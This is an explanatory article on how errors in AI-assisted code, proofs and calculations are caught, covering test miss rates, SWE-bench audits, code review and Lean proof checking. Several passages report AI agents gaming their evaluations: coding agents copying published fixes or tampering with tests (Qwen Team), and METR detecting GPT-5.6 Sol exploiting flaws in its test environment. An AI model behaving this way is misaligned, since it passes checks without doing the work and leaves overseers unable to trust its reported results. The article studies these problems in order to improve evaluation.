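# How errors in AI-assisted work are caught: execution, formal proof and peer review across scientific and engineering fields

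## What a check establishes, and the two ways it can be wrong

Verification means deciding whether a finished piece of work is correct. Programmers run their code, mathematicians referee each other's proofs, and engineers read through each other's calculations. Most of these practices date from when people wrote the work and other people could more or less keep up with reading it. AI systems have increased the volume of work to check. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematics manuscripts generated by its systems, and only some came with proofs that a computer can check. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, expect software to check most such work, if it is checked at all. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes verification as the step that has become laborious.

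Suppose an AI system produces a function that sorts a list, a proof in a formal language, and a calculation showing that a steel beam will not buckle. A programmer checks the function by running it on some inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Software called a proof assistant, such as Lean, checks every step of the proof using a small program called the kernel, which either accepts or rejects the proof. An engineer checks the beam calculation by reading it.

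*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) includes a real counterpart to the sorting function. Code Llama 7B, an older open model, wrote a function to put number words such as "three" and "one" in order. The function passed the standard tests but removed duplicates, so "two one one" came back as "one two". The standard tests missed this because none of them repeats a word, but a larger set of tests caught it.

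### Claim, artefact and verdict

Eigner and his co-authors distinguish three things in any check. The *claim* is what the author says is true of the work, in words, formulas, tables or figures. The *artefact* is what the check examines, such as a program, a formal theorem, a statistical script or a simulation model. The *verdict* is the result of the check, such as "tests passed", "proof accepted" or, from a journal, "accept with minor revisions".

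There are two gaps between these objects. The checking gap is between the artefact and the verdict, and good tools nearly close it. If a kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement does follow from the axioms. The fidelity gap is between the claim and the artefact, where fidelity is how closely the artefact matches the claim. No tool closes this gap, because a tool receives only the artefact. If the artefact states a slightly different theorem or leaves out part of the data, the verdict is still correct for that artefact, but it doesn't establish the original claim.

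In an example from Eigner and colleagues, an input file gave the largest value of x·e^(−x), for x ≥ 0, as 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, which is 0.36788 to five places. Lean refuted the claim when 0.37 was read as an exact figure and proved it when 0.37 was read as rounded to two places. Which result matters for the paper depends on what the author meant. Only the author can settle that, so procedures for auditing fidelity keep a person involved.

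The faulty sorting function is also an example of the fidelity gap. It did pass on the handful of lists tested, but the claim covers every list of number words. In the beam example, the second engineer reads the author's own pages, so the claim and the artefact are nearly the same document, though the pages may still describe supports that the real beam won't have. Most of the risk here is in the checking gap, because a qualified reader may miss the wrong buckling length on page three.

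### From running to reading

A field has an *executable standard* when its practitioners settle whether work is correct by running a check that needs no human judgment. It has a *paper-based standard* when qualified people settle this by reading a written argument, calculation or report. Much work falls between the two.

Data analysis is a middle case, because only part of checking it requires judgment. Anyone with the data and the script can rerun the analysis and see whether the same numbers come out, but a reader has to judge whether the author should have excluded forty patients or corrected for running twenty tests. Eigner and colleagues describe a toolchain that runs each analysis in both Python and R and compares the results number by number. They explain that agreement shows the computation is right for those data and that plan, but leaves open whether the plan was the right analysis.

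They set out the same division for proofs and simulations, and tested code and written calculations fit the scheme as well:

| Work | A favourable verdict establishes | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether that statement is the author's claim |
| Program with tests | The right output on the inputs tried | Every other input, and whether the tests ask for the right thing |
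| Statistical script | Estimates and tests for those data and that model | Whether the data, model and test are the ones in the paper |
| Physical simulation | A solution of the equations as the computer approximates them | Whether the model, parameters and mesh are the ones in the paper |
| Written calculation | A qualified reader found no error worth stopping for | Whether there was one |

Some work relies on peer review because people disagree about what a right answer would be. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states as a proposition that no deterministic checker can be perfectly accurate where judgments of correctness differ from person to person. Other work relies on peer review because nobody has found a check that a computer can run.

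*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets a strict standard for executable checks: a verifier's acceptances must track the truth, checking must take far less work than producing, and the verifier must hold up against a producer trained to get past it. It finds that only proof kernels, program execution and the rules of games meet this standard. Including program execution seems generous, because running a program reliably shows what it did but not whether that was right. Judging that requires a *test oracle*, a source of expected results, which somebody has to write.

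### Misses, false rejections and what gets through

A check can accept wrong work or reject correct work. The *miss rate*, m, is the share of wrong outputs that the check accepts. The *false rejection rate*, r, is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Machine-learning papers mostly call these the false positive and false negative rates. A user of accepted work wants to know what share of it is wrong. That share depends on both rates and on p, the share of outputs that were correct before the check.

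Take 1,000 outputs from a producer that is right four times in five, so that p = 0.8, and a check with r = 0.05. Of the 800 correct outputs, the check accepts 760. Of the 200 wrong ones, it accepts 200 times m. A very good check, with m = 0.01, lets 2 wrong outputs through, and 2 out of 762 is about 0.3%. A weak check, with m = 0.7, lets 140 through, and 140 out of 900 is about 16%. In general, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is:

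(1 − p)m / [(1 − p)m + p(1 − r)]

If the producer is worse, with p = 0.5, the same weak check accepts 350 wrong outputs and 475 correct ones, so about 42% of the accepted work is wrong. With the very good check, the figure would be only about 1%.

Before checking, the odds that an output is wrong are (1 − p) to p. Acceptance multiplies those odds by m/(1 − r), whatever the value of p. The multiplier is about 0.01 for the very good check and about 0.74 for the weak one, so the error rate among outputs the weak check accepts is only modestly lower than the producer's own. *Odds Law* (2026) values checkers by a likelihood ratio of this kind.

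*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines verifier gain as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the producer's unaided accuracy. With p = 0.8, the very good check raises accuracy from 80% to 99.7%, a gain of nearly 20 points, and the weak one raises it to about 84%. The gain is also the most that accuracy can improve by having the producer retry until an answer passes.

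A modest false rejection rate hardly changes these figures, but it means that people throw away or redo good work. It also limits how strict a check can usefully be, since a referee who rejects every paper has a miss rate of zero but rejects all the good papers too. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* therefore aims for a verifier that rejects as much wrong work as possible while keeping false rejections under a small fixed limit. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) presents tests for mathematical planning models that an AI system has written. The tests draw on established theory about how an optimal plan changes when the data change. They cannot reject a correct model, but there are provable limits on what they can detect, so r is zero and m is above zero.

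The miss rate m depends on what counts as wrong. A proof kernel's miss rate is close to zero when measured against the artefact, but it can be considerably higher when measured against the claim, because a false claim gets through whenever its translation happens to be a true theorem with a valid proof. If that happened to one false claim in twenty, m would be 0.05. With p = 0.8 and r = 0.05, about 1.3% of the accepted results would then be wrong, even if the kernel never made a mistake. The miss rate against the claim is the relevant one for anyone who means to rely on the result.

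The formula also uses a single p for all tasks, but in practice errors cluster on the hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues model this with values they observed for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on a standard set of short programming problems. Llama gets 87% of its attempts right on the easy problems, which make up 58% of the set, and 13% on the rest. The tests accept all correct code and a quarter of wrong code. With these values in the formula, about 4% of accepted solutions to easy problems are wrong, compared with about 63% for hard ones.

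Retrying makes this worse. A rejection is evidence that the problem is hard, so second attempts go mostly to hard problems. With the same values, roughly one in six solutions that pass on the first attempt is wrong, compared with roughly two in five of those that pass only on the second. If an AI system retries until its tests pass, the solutions that took the most attempts will therefore be the least reliable, and the test results will not distinguish them from the rest.

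### Whether checking is easier than doing

How low a field can keep its miss rate depends on how much effort checking takes. People have long had the intuition that checking an answer is easier than finding one, and in July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei built a general claim on it in his post *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. The post begins with examples showing that the difference in effort varies by task. A sudoku takes a while to solve but a moment to check, whereas checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes seconds to propose but years to test.

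From this Wei derives what he calls verifier's law: the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions for verifiability:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely;
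- the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

The law is about training, but its first four conditions also describe the executable end of the scale fairly well. Wei also observes that people can move a task towards that end by doing work in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and test cases with ample coverage do the same for a coding exercise.

Some evidence supports the intuition. Lu and colleagues had AI models check each other's answers on nine sets of problems. Checking helped more on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than on questions of specialist or general knowledge. Their explanation is that checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counted the tool calls that AI agents needed to find an answer on the web and to confirm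 one. Confirming took fewer calls for most tasks, and the difference grew as the tasks got harder.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to open-ended mathematics problems, step by step, and compared the results with human marking. The models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly, which the paper presents as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But a checker that approved every step would agree with the human markers on exactly the steps that were right, so its score would equal the share written correctly. The result therefore shows only that the models did better than they would have by approving every step.

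The LessWrong post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* disputes the intuition that checking a solution is easier than finding one. That intuition comes largely from computer science, particularly from NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Checking is unsurprisingly easier than solving within NP, because the class is defined by ease of checking. Outside NP, checking can be harder. For example, it is trivial to write a program that halts, meaning that it finishes instead of running forever, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts.

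The halting example is weaker than it looks because a producer can supply a *witness*, extra information that makes the check easy. The programming newsletter Computer Things gives the example of a statement that the program halts in N steps, which anyone can confirm by running it for N steps. Commenters under the LessWrong post point out that a client who can't tell whether a contractor's program halts can send it back and ask for one where it is obvious.

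The objection still holds for claims that have no short witness. An attack is enough to prove that a program has a security hole, but the claim that it has none covers every input anyone might ever send. Wei's example of an easy check is a website like Instagram, since a layperson can quickly see whether it works. That doesn't establish that the site is secure, and the paper on web search lists showing that code is free of vulnerabilities as a hard check. One participant in the LessWrong discussion makes a similar point about peer review, saying that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody requires reviewers to catch every problem. Reviewing takes little work at the miss rate m that journals tolerate, and could take a great deal at a much lower one.

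The objection has most force when the producer is working to pass the check. This doesn't require malice, since training an AI system against a set of tests rewards whatever passes them. A miss rate measured on ordinary mistakes then stops applying, because the remaining errors are increasingly ones the check can't detect, and the multiplier m/(1 − r) rises towards one. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen models, documents this for coding agents. Some agents fetched the published fix from the internet or tampered with the tests. The rate of tasks "resolved" through such shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56% after the team added a quality judge and began monitoring what the agents did. The team argues that the old intuition is now reversing for coding agents, because plausible solutions are easy to produce and checking them reliably is harder.

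A hopeful reply in the LessWrong thread is that a second AI system could point out the hidden flaw, and that people can usually recognise a flaw once they are shown it. That seems right, but it only produces a list of known problems. If the list is empty, how reassuring that is depends on how good the second system is at finding flaws.

Wei's intuition therefore holds best where the producer must supply a witness and there is a check the producer can't game. Formal proof is the clearest case. The proof is the witness, and a sound kernel rejects a bad proof whether the producer is hostile or careless, so the remaining danger is in the fidelity gap. The sorting function comes close, since sorting has a short, exact specification and a producer could be asked to prove that the code meets it. Requiring the code to pass a handful of tests is much weaker. The intuition holds least well for claims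 that only time or the physical world can settle. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites thalidomide, which chemists could synthesise well before biologists could verify its long-term effects.

The four pages of the beam calculation are a kind of witness because they lay out the steps, but a person has to judge each one. The better an AI system is at writing plausible engineering prose, the more easily its errors get past readers. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), on researchers who hand whole tasks to AI agents, argues that the tasks most worth delegating are also the hardest to verify. It predicts that most errors will enter through plausible output that a tired researcher accepts, rather than through spectacular failures.

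## Running code against tests

A software test has five parts. The requirement is what the program must do, such as sorting number words into numerical order. A tester picks an input, such as "three one two". The test oracle supplies the expected result, "one two three". The harness is software that runs the program on the input and compares the output with the expected result. The verdict is a pass or a fail. Developers collect tests into a suite and usually rerun the whole suite after every change.

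The harness and the oracle can both be wrong. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) audit 33 studies of software that repairs other software with patches, which are changes to a program's code. They describe how researchers reran the patches of some early repair systems and found that certain harnesses had checked only a crude stand-in for the output. One setup let the patched program help judge its own tests. A pass recorded by such a harness doesn't show that the program passed its tests.

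An oracle can be a line in an existing test, a newly written expected result, another program that already does the job, or a person's judgment. Wu and colleagues point out that running more inputs doesn't make the expected results more correct. If the tester of the number-word function had believed that repeated words should be removed, the suite would have passed Code Llama's faulty version and failed a correct one.

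### What a finite suite leaves open

A test suite checks a program only on the inputs it includes, so programs that behave differently on other inputs can all pass. Even a function that adds two 32-bit integers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. Program repair researchers therefore call a patch *plausible* if it passes its test suite and *correct* only if it meets the requirement.

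Suppose a fault affects one input in 1,000. A randomly chosen test misses it with probability 0.999, so 1,000 independent tests all miss it with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Reducing that probability below 5% takes about 3,000 tests, and below 1% about 4,600. Passing 1,000 random tests is good evidence only that a program fails on fewer than about 3 inputs in 1,000. The same 1,000 tests would miss a fault that affects one input in a million 99.9% of the time.

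This arithmetic applies when test inputs are drawn from the same distribution as users' inputs. Most developers instead choose test inputs by hand, which works well for catching faults they have thought of. A thousand more lists without a repeated word would not have exposed the fault in the number-word function.

Developers often measure *coverage*, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. Low coverage is a clear warning, since tests can't catch a fault in a line they never run. High coverage is weaker evidence that the tests are adequate, because a test can run a faulty line without checking the result that line affects.

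### Properties, fuzzing and mutants

Property-based testing replaces individual expected results with rules that every result must obey. The number-word function needs only two rules. Its output must be in ascending order, and it must contain the same words as the input, counting repeats. Software then generates thousands of lists, runs the function on each, and checks the output against the rules. The second rule would have caught the faulty function on the first list with a repeated word. This method lowers the miss rate because nobody has to write an expected result for each input, but it depends on having the right rules. A function that always returned an empty list would pass if the only rule were about order.

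Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of strange or malformed inputs, often favouring those that reach code no earlier input has reached. Its oracle checks only whether the program crashes, hangs or corrupts its memory. Fuzzing lowers the miss rate for those faults, which include many security holes, but it does not catch wrong answers. It would miss the fault in the number-word function, which never crashes.

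Mutation testing measures how well a test suite catches faults. The tester makes small changes to a working program, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", and counts how many of the altered versions, or mutants, the suite catches. The share it misses estimates the suite's miss rate for similar faults. Mutation testing lowers that rate only if somebody writes new tests that catch the missed mutants. The estimate is imperfect because some mutants behave exactly like the original program and programmers' real mistakes may look different.

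Much of the recent evidence on tests comes from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems that users reported in open-source Python projects. An AI agent receives the report and the project's code and writes a patch. The patch is then run against hidden tests, most of which come from the project developers' own fix. Some tests fail before the fix and pass after it, while others check that existing features still work. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers screen 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Pro is a later, harder set with 731 public tasks.

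*Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied mutation testing to SWE-bench Verified by altering the developers' fixes. In 77% of tasks, at least one altered fix passed all the original tests. In one task, from the web framework Django, the developers had changed how the function `escape` formats text and updated a second function, `urlize`, which reads that text. One agent's patch changed only `escape`, but it passed because the tests never ran `urlize`.

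The 77% counts every task with at least one surviving variant, so it is not a miss rate. The effect on real patches was smaller. Li and colleagues wrote 1,014 new tests for 211 tasks, and each test had to pass on the developers' fix and fail on a surviving variant. With these tests, the scores of the ten best agents fell by 4.2% to 9.0%.

### Correct code that fails

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, and according to OpenAI's summary, at least that share have tests that reject working solutions.

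In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the developers' solution. One test imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a patch that did the same job under another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description left out. One description covered only one problem with a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three problems.

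These 138 tasks are the ones a strong model kept failing, so they would include a disproportionate share of the tasks with over-strict tests. About 82 of them are flawed, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. The audit gives no figure for the other 362 tasks.

Over-strict tests also favour models whose training data included the answer. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions, which are public and had evidently been in the training data. Its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors had judged almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning recalled a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description didn't state.

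OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation in July. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI used an automated filter to flag 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 of these (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate review with five engineers per task confirmed 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter did not flag.

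The broken tasks include some whose tests check too little, as well as those whose tests are too strict. Weak testing was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents' for 4.1%. The best score on the public tasks had meanwhile reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests account for some of those passes, and lucky guesses about unstated details or copying may account for others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied existing solutions.

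Proving that a test is too strict is harder than proving that it is too weak, because a patch that fails may be wrong, while a single wrong patch that passes exposes a weak test. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two AI models compare each task's description with its tests, and flagged the task if both models classified the tests as too strict. On 206 tasks where earlier audits and results showed whether the tests were too strict, this method flagged 89% of the tasks with over-strict tests and 4% of those with sound tests. Across the full benchmarks, it flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% of those in Pro.

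They then had an AI model loosen the flagged tests in Verified and regraded 2,186 patches from the 30 best submissions that had failed those tests. This time, 61% passed. Some of these patches are probably wrong and passed only because the tests were looser. When Aggarwal and Hu had tests loosened in the same way for tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed there too. Counting all the newly passing patches as correct would add 33 to 60 tasks to each submission's total. An average submission in this group passes about 373 of the 500 tasks, so the original tests would be rejecting roughly 8% to 14% of its correct patches, if its existing passes are all correct.

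### Wrong code that passes

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) rechecked the passing patches of three AI tools on SWE-bench Verified in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers edited for the fix. When the researchers ran all of each project's test files, 7.8% of the passing patches failed.

Wang and colleagues also had an AI model write tests to find inputs on which a patch and the developers' fix behave differently, and it found such inputs for 29.6% of the passing patches. Different behaviour can be equally acceptable, so this figure is not the share of wrong patches, though later papers sometimes quote it that way, as Li and colleagues do. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the patches that behaved differently by hand and were certain that 28.6% of those were wrong. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches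 are wrong, which would make the tools' scores about 6 percentage points too high.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, from the 30 best agents on SWE-bench Verified. They generated tests for code that the original suite had not run, then added tests that catch deliberately faulty patches. The new suites rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.78%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. An older tool for generating tests had rejected only 105 of the same patches, about 1%. When a study finds few faulty patches that the original tests missed, its added tests may therefore have been too weak to find more.

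Yu and colleagues inspected their stronger tests and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks wrongly required patches to match details of the developers' fix, so they repaired those tests. Excluding the 53 tasks gives 1,683 rejections, or about 15%. They also read 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others.

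*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered fewer patches but more benchmarks, with 4,487 passing runs of recent models across five benchmarks. An AI agent compared each patch with the task description and wrote tests for requirements that the patch seemed to violate. A test counted only if the reference solution passed it and a second AI agent agreed that the description called for the behaviour it checked. By this standard, 34.4% of the passing runs were wrong, and the share varied widely between benchmarks.

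Those differences depend on how often the agents were right to begin with, as well as on the tests. The published counts allow a rough estimate of the miss rate alone. If every run that failed the original tests was wrong, the wrong runs are the failed ones plus the refuted ones, and the miss rate is the number of refuted runs divided by that total.

| Benchmark | Runs | Passed | Refuted | Share of passes refuted | Implied miss rate |
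|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 24% |
| SkillsBench | 85 | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 27% |
| SWE-Marathon | 79 | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 23% |

The implied miss rate is about a quarter on all five benchmarks. Yao and colleagues point out that the two with the highest refuted shares, DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon, use tests that their makers wrote from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of inherited ones. On these figures, the purpose-built tests miss wrong code about as often as the inherited tests, and the refuted shares are higher because the agents got fewer of those tasks right. In the model by Stroebl and colleagues, which concerned much shorter problems, a quarter of wrong code also passed the tests.

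The true miss rate could well be higher, because some correct patches failed over-strict tests. If half of the failures on Verified were correct patches, the miss rate there would be nearly 40%. The rate could also be lower, since the audit relies on AI agents to decide what a description requires. In a cheaper version of the method, Yao and colleagues replayed each accepted test on other runs of the same task. This refuted 1,863 runs on three benchmarks, compared with 1,265 for the full audit, which agreed with only about half of the 1,863. They attribute the disagreement mainly to descriptions that leave the required behaviour unclear, so that whether the code is wrong depends on how one reads the task.

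### What maintainers would accept

The research organisation METR, which measures what AI systems can do, instead asked the people who maintain the software. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models. (A PR, or pull request, is the usual way for a developer to submit a patch, and merging one means accepting it into the project.) The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and they didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

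The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, so METR used that rate as the baseline. A model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time would therefore score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic ones, and METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests.

The maintainers were judging the broader question of whether a patch was fit to join the project, so this half is not a miss rate in the same sense as the quarter above. Some of their objections were about style, and others were that the patch broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem. The news site The Decoder emphasises that many rejections were for these functional failures.

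METR qualifies its conclusions because the models had one attempt and, unlike a human contributor, no chance to respond to comments. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so later models may do better. The maintainers also had no automatic checks available, although they knew that the patches had passed tests.

METR's check for false rejections found a lower rate than the audits did. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found valid patches for only one task, whereas Aggarwal and Hu flagged 23% of the benchmark. With only 27 tasks, the difference could partly be chance. The two standards also differ, because a patch can do what the report asks, fail an over-strict test, and still not be good enough to merge.

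### Work fitted to the tests

An agent on SWE-bench should never see the tests that grade it. But in ordinary development, and in much of the training of AI systems, the person or AI writing the code sees the test results and revises the code until they are good. Code that passes the tests is then kept even if it doesn't meet the requirement.

Tests that catch almost every wrong patch can still let through more wrong patches than correct ones if a repair program generates enough wrong ones. Suppose it generates 1,000 wrong patches for every correct one, and the tests miss only 1% of the wrong ones. Ten wrong patches will pass along with the correct one, so about 91% of the passing patches are wrong. Wu and colleagues describe an analysis of two older repair programs in which wrong patches that passed outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When those programs accepted an early patch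 that passed, letting them consider more candidates made them find fewer correct repairs. Another study they discuss found that novice programmers also wrote patches that passed the visible tests but failed others.

Some AI systems get a good score without doing the task. METR (2026) found this in June when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a flaw in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

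The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, though both come from the same model on the same tasks. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have completed some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving out the runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Based on other benchmark scores and the general trend, it judges that the model is not far ahead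 of its rivals. Even the lowest estimate depends on how much of the cheating METR detected, because any it missed counts as success.

The usual defence is to withhold some tests. Wu and colleagues recommend withholding both the tests and their results until the producer has finalised its patch, and reporting which tests it could see. Fresh tests written by an AI model help less if the same model wrote the patch, because it can misread the task the same way in both. The Qwen Team's experience with its coding agents suggests that developers also need to check how an agent reached its result.

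### What tests do not reach, and code review

Some requirements rarely appear in a test suite. Most tests use inputs typical of ordinary users, so they reveal little about security. Testing performance under load requires simulating thousands of simultaneous users, whereas a normal suite makes one request at a time on an otherwise idle machine. Maintainability, or how easily other developers can understand and change the code, produces no output that a test could check. Tests also miss requirements that nobody has thought of. A mathematical proof about a program can cover every input, but it too needs a written specification.

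Code review catches some of the problems that tests miss. Before a project merges a change, a second developer reads it and either accepts it or asks for corrections. A reviewer can notice that a function is needlessly long or that a password ends up in a log file. In the Django example, a reviewer who knew that `urlize` reads the output of `escape` could have seen that half the fix was missing.

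The METR study gives some idea of what review adds to testing for AI-written code. The share of patches that maintainers accepted hardly rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, but many more of the rejected patches passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Anthropic models. Test scores alone would have shown the change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus as plain progress and largely missed the later improvement in quality.

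Review is also inconsistent. If all 47 human patches were good, the maintainers wrongly rejected 32% of them, a false rejection rate well above the rough estimate for the tests. That figure probably overstates the maintainers' error, because a project's standards change over the years and its original reviewers could discuss a patch with its author. On average, the maintainers judged the human patches about 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of the rejections were presumably over details.

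Even with good evidence, a reader sometimes can't tell whether a patch is correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 patches that behaved differently from the developers' fixes. For each one, they had the problem report, the developers' fix and a test that showed exactly where the behavior differed. Yao and colleagues note that most of these patches still couldn't be judged right or wrong, often because the report didn't say what the program should do in the disputed case.

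The METR study counted how many patches maintainers rejected among those that had passed the tests. It was not designed to measure how many faults reviewers miss in AI-written code. Measuring that would require having maintainers review patches with known faults, or running a stronger set of tests on the patches they accepted.

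## Proofs checked by a computer

Mathematicians rely on proofs rather than tests because a mathematical claim usually covers infinitely many cases, and a rule that holds for the first trillion whole numbers can fail for the next one. The two relevant proof assistants are Lean, which began at Microsoft in the early 2010s as a tool for verifying software, and Rocq, an older system formerly called Coq.

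### Statements as types, proofs as terms

Programming languages sort data into types. The value 7 has the type "whole number", and a function that counts the letters in a word has the type "from text to whole number". In a strict language, a program that passes text to a function that takes a number will not run. Lean extends this idea to mathematics. A statement is a type, a proof of it is a term (an expression) of that type, and checking the proof means checking that the term has that type.

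A proof of "p and q" is a pair containing a proof of p and a proof of q. A proof of "if p then q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. A proof that every whole number has some property is a function that takes a number and returns a proof that the number has the property, so a finite text can cover infinitely many cases.

Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) :
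    p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces two arbitrary statements, p and q. The second line gives the statement to prove, that if p and q hold, then q and p hold. The third line is the proof, a function that takes a proof h of "p and q" and swaps its two halves. Without the swap, the result would be a proof of "p and q", and Lean would reject it because the types differ.

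People mostly write long proofs with tactics instead. These are commands such as "simplify this" or "argue by induction", which a program called the elaborator turns into terms. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* describes the elaborator as huge and open to extension by anyone, and the kernel as small and limited to checking the resulting terms. A buggy tactic should at worst produce a bad term, which the kernel rejects.

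### What has to be trusted

Anyone who relies on a Lean proof has to trust the kernel, the axioms and the statement. Trusting the kernel also means trusting the computer that runs it.

Axioms are statements that the kernel accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction. The third picks an element from any collection that isn't empty. Authors can add their own axioms, and the kernel will accept even one that asserts the theorem they were supposed to prove. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so anyone who runs it can easily spot such an axiom.

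The statement matters because Lean will compile a wrong one. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog. Fermat's Last Theorem rules out positive whole-number solutions to aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural-looking Lean version covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. That mistake does little harm, because nobody can prove the false version. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove than the intended theorem is more dangerous.

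In *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Freer and Subramanian (2026) consider the design a natural fit for AI because nobody has to trust whoever found the proof.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

The largest test of this arrangement so far concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when s is greater than 1. Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers in a standard way. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The positions of these other zeros determine how far the distribution of prime numbers can stray from its average.

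On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann* reports that the work took about six weeks. Alpöge chose the direction and the analogies to explore, and by his own account he fell far behind Claude near the end. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. He estimated that the argument would fill more than 250,000 pages in ordinary language. No human has read the proof in full, which would take a referee 34 years at twenty pages a day.

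Eight days earlier, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any claim that Lean has checked a proof: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof passed on all four counts. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts review additions to it.) Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran his own checks with Claude Code and published a detailed log of them as *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

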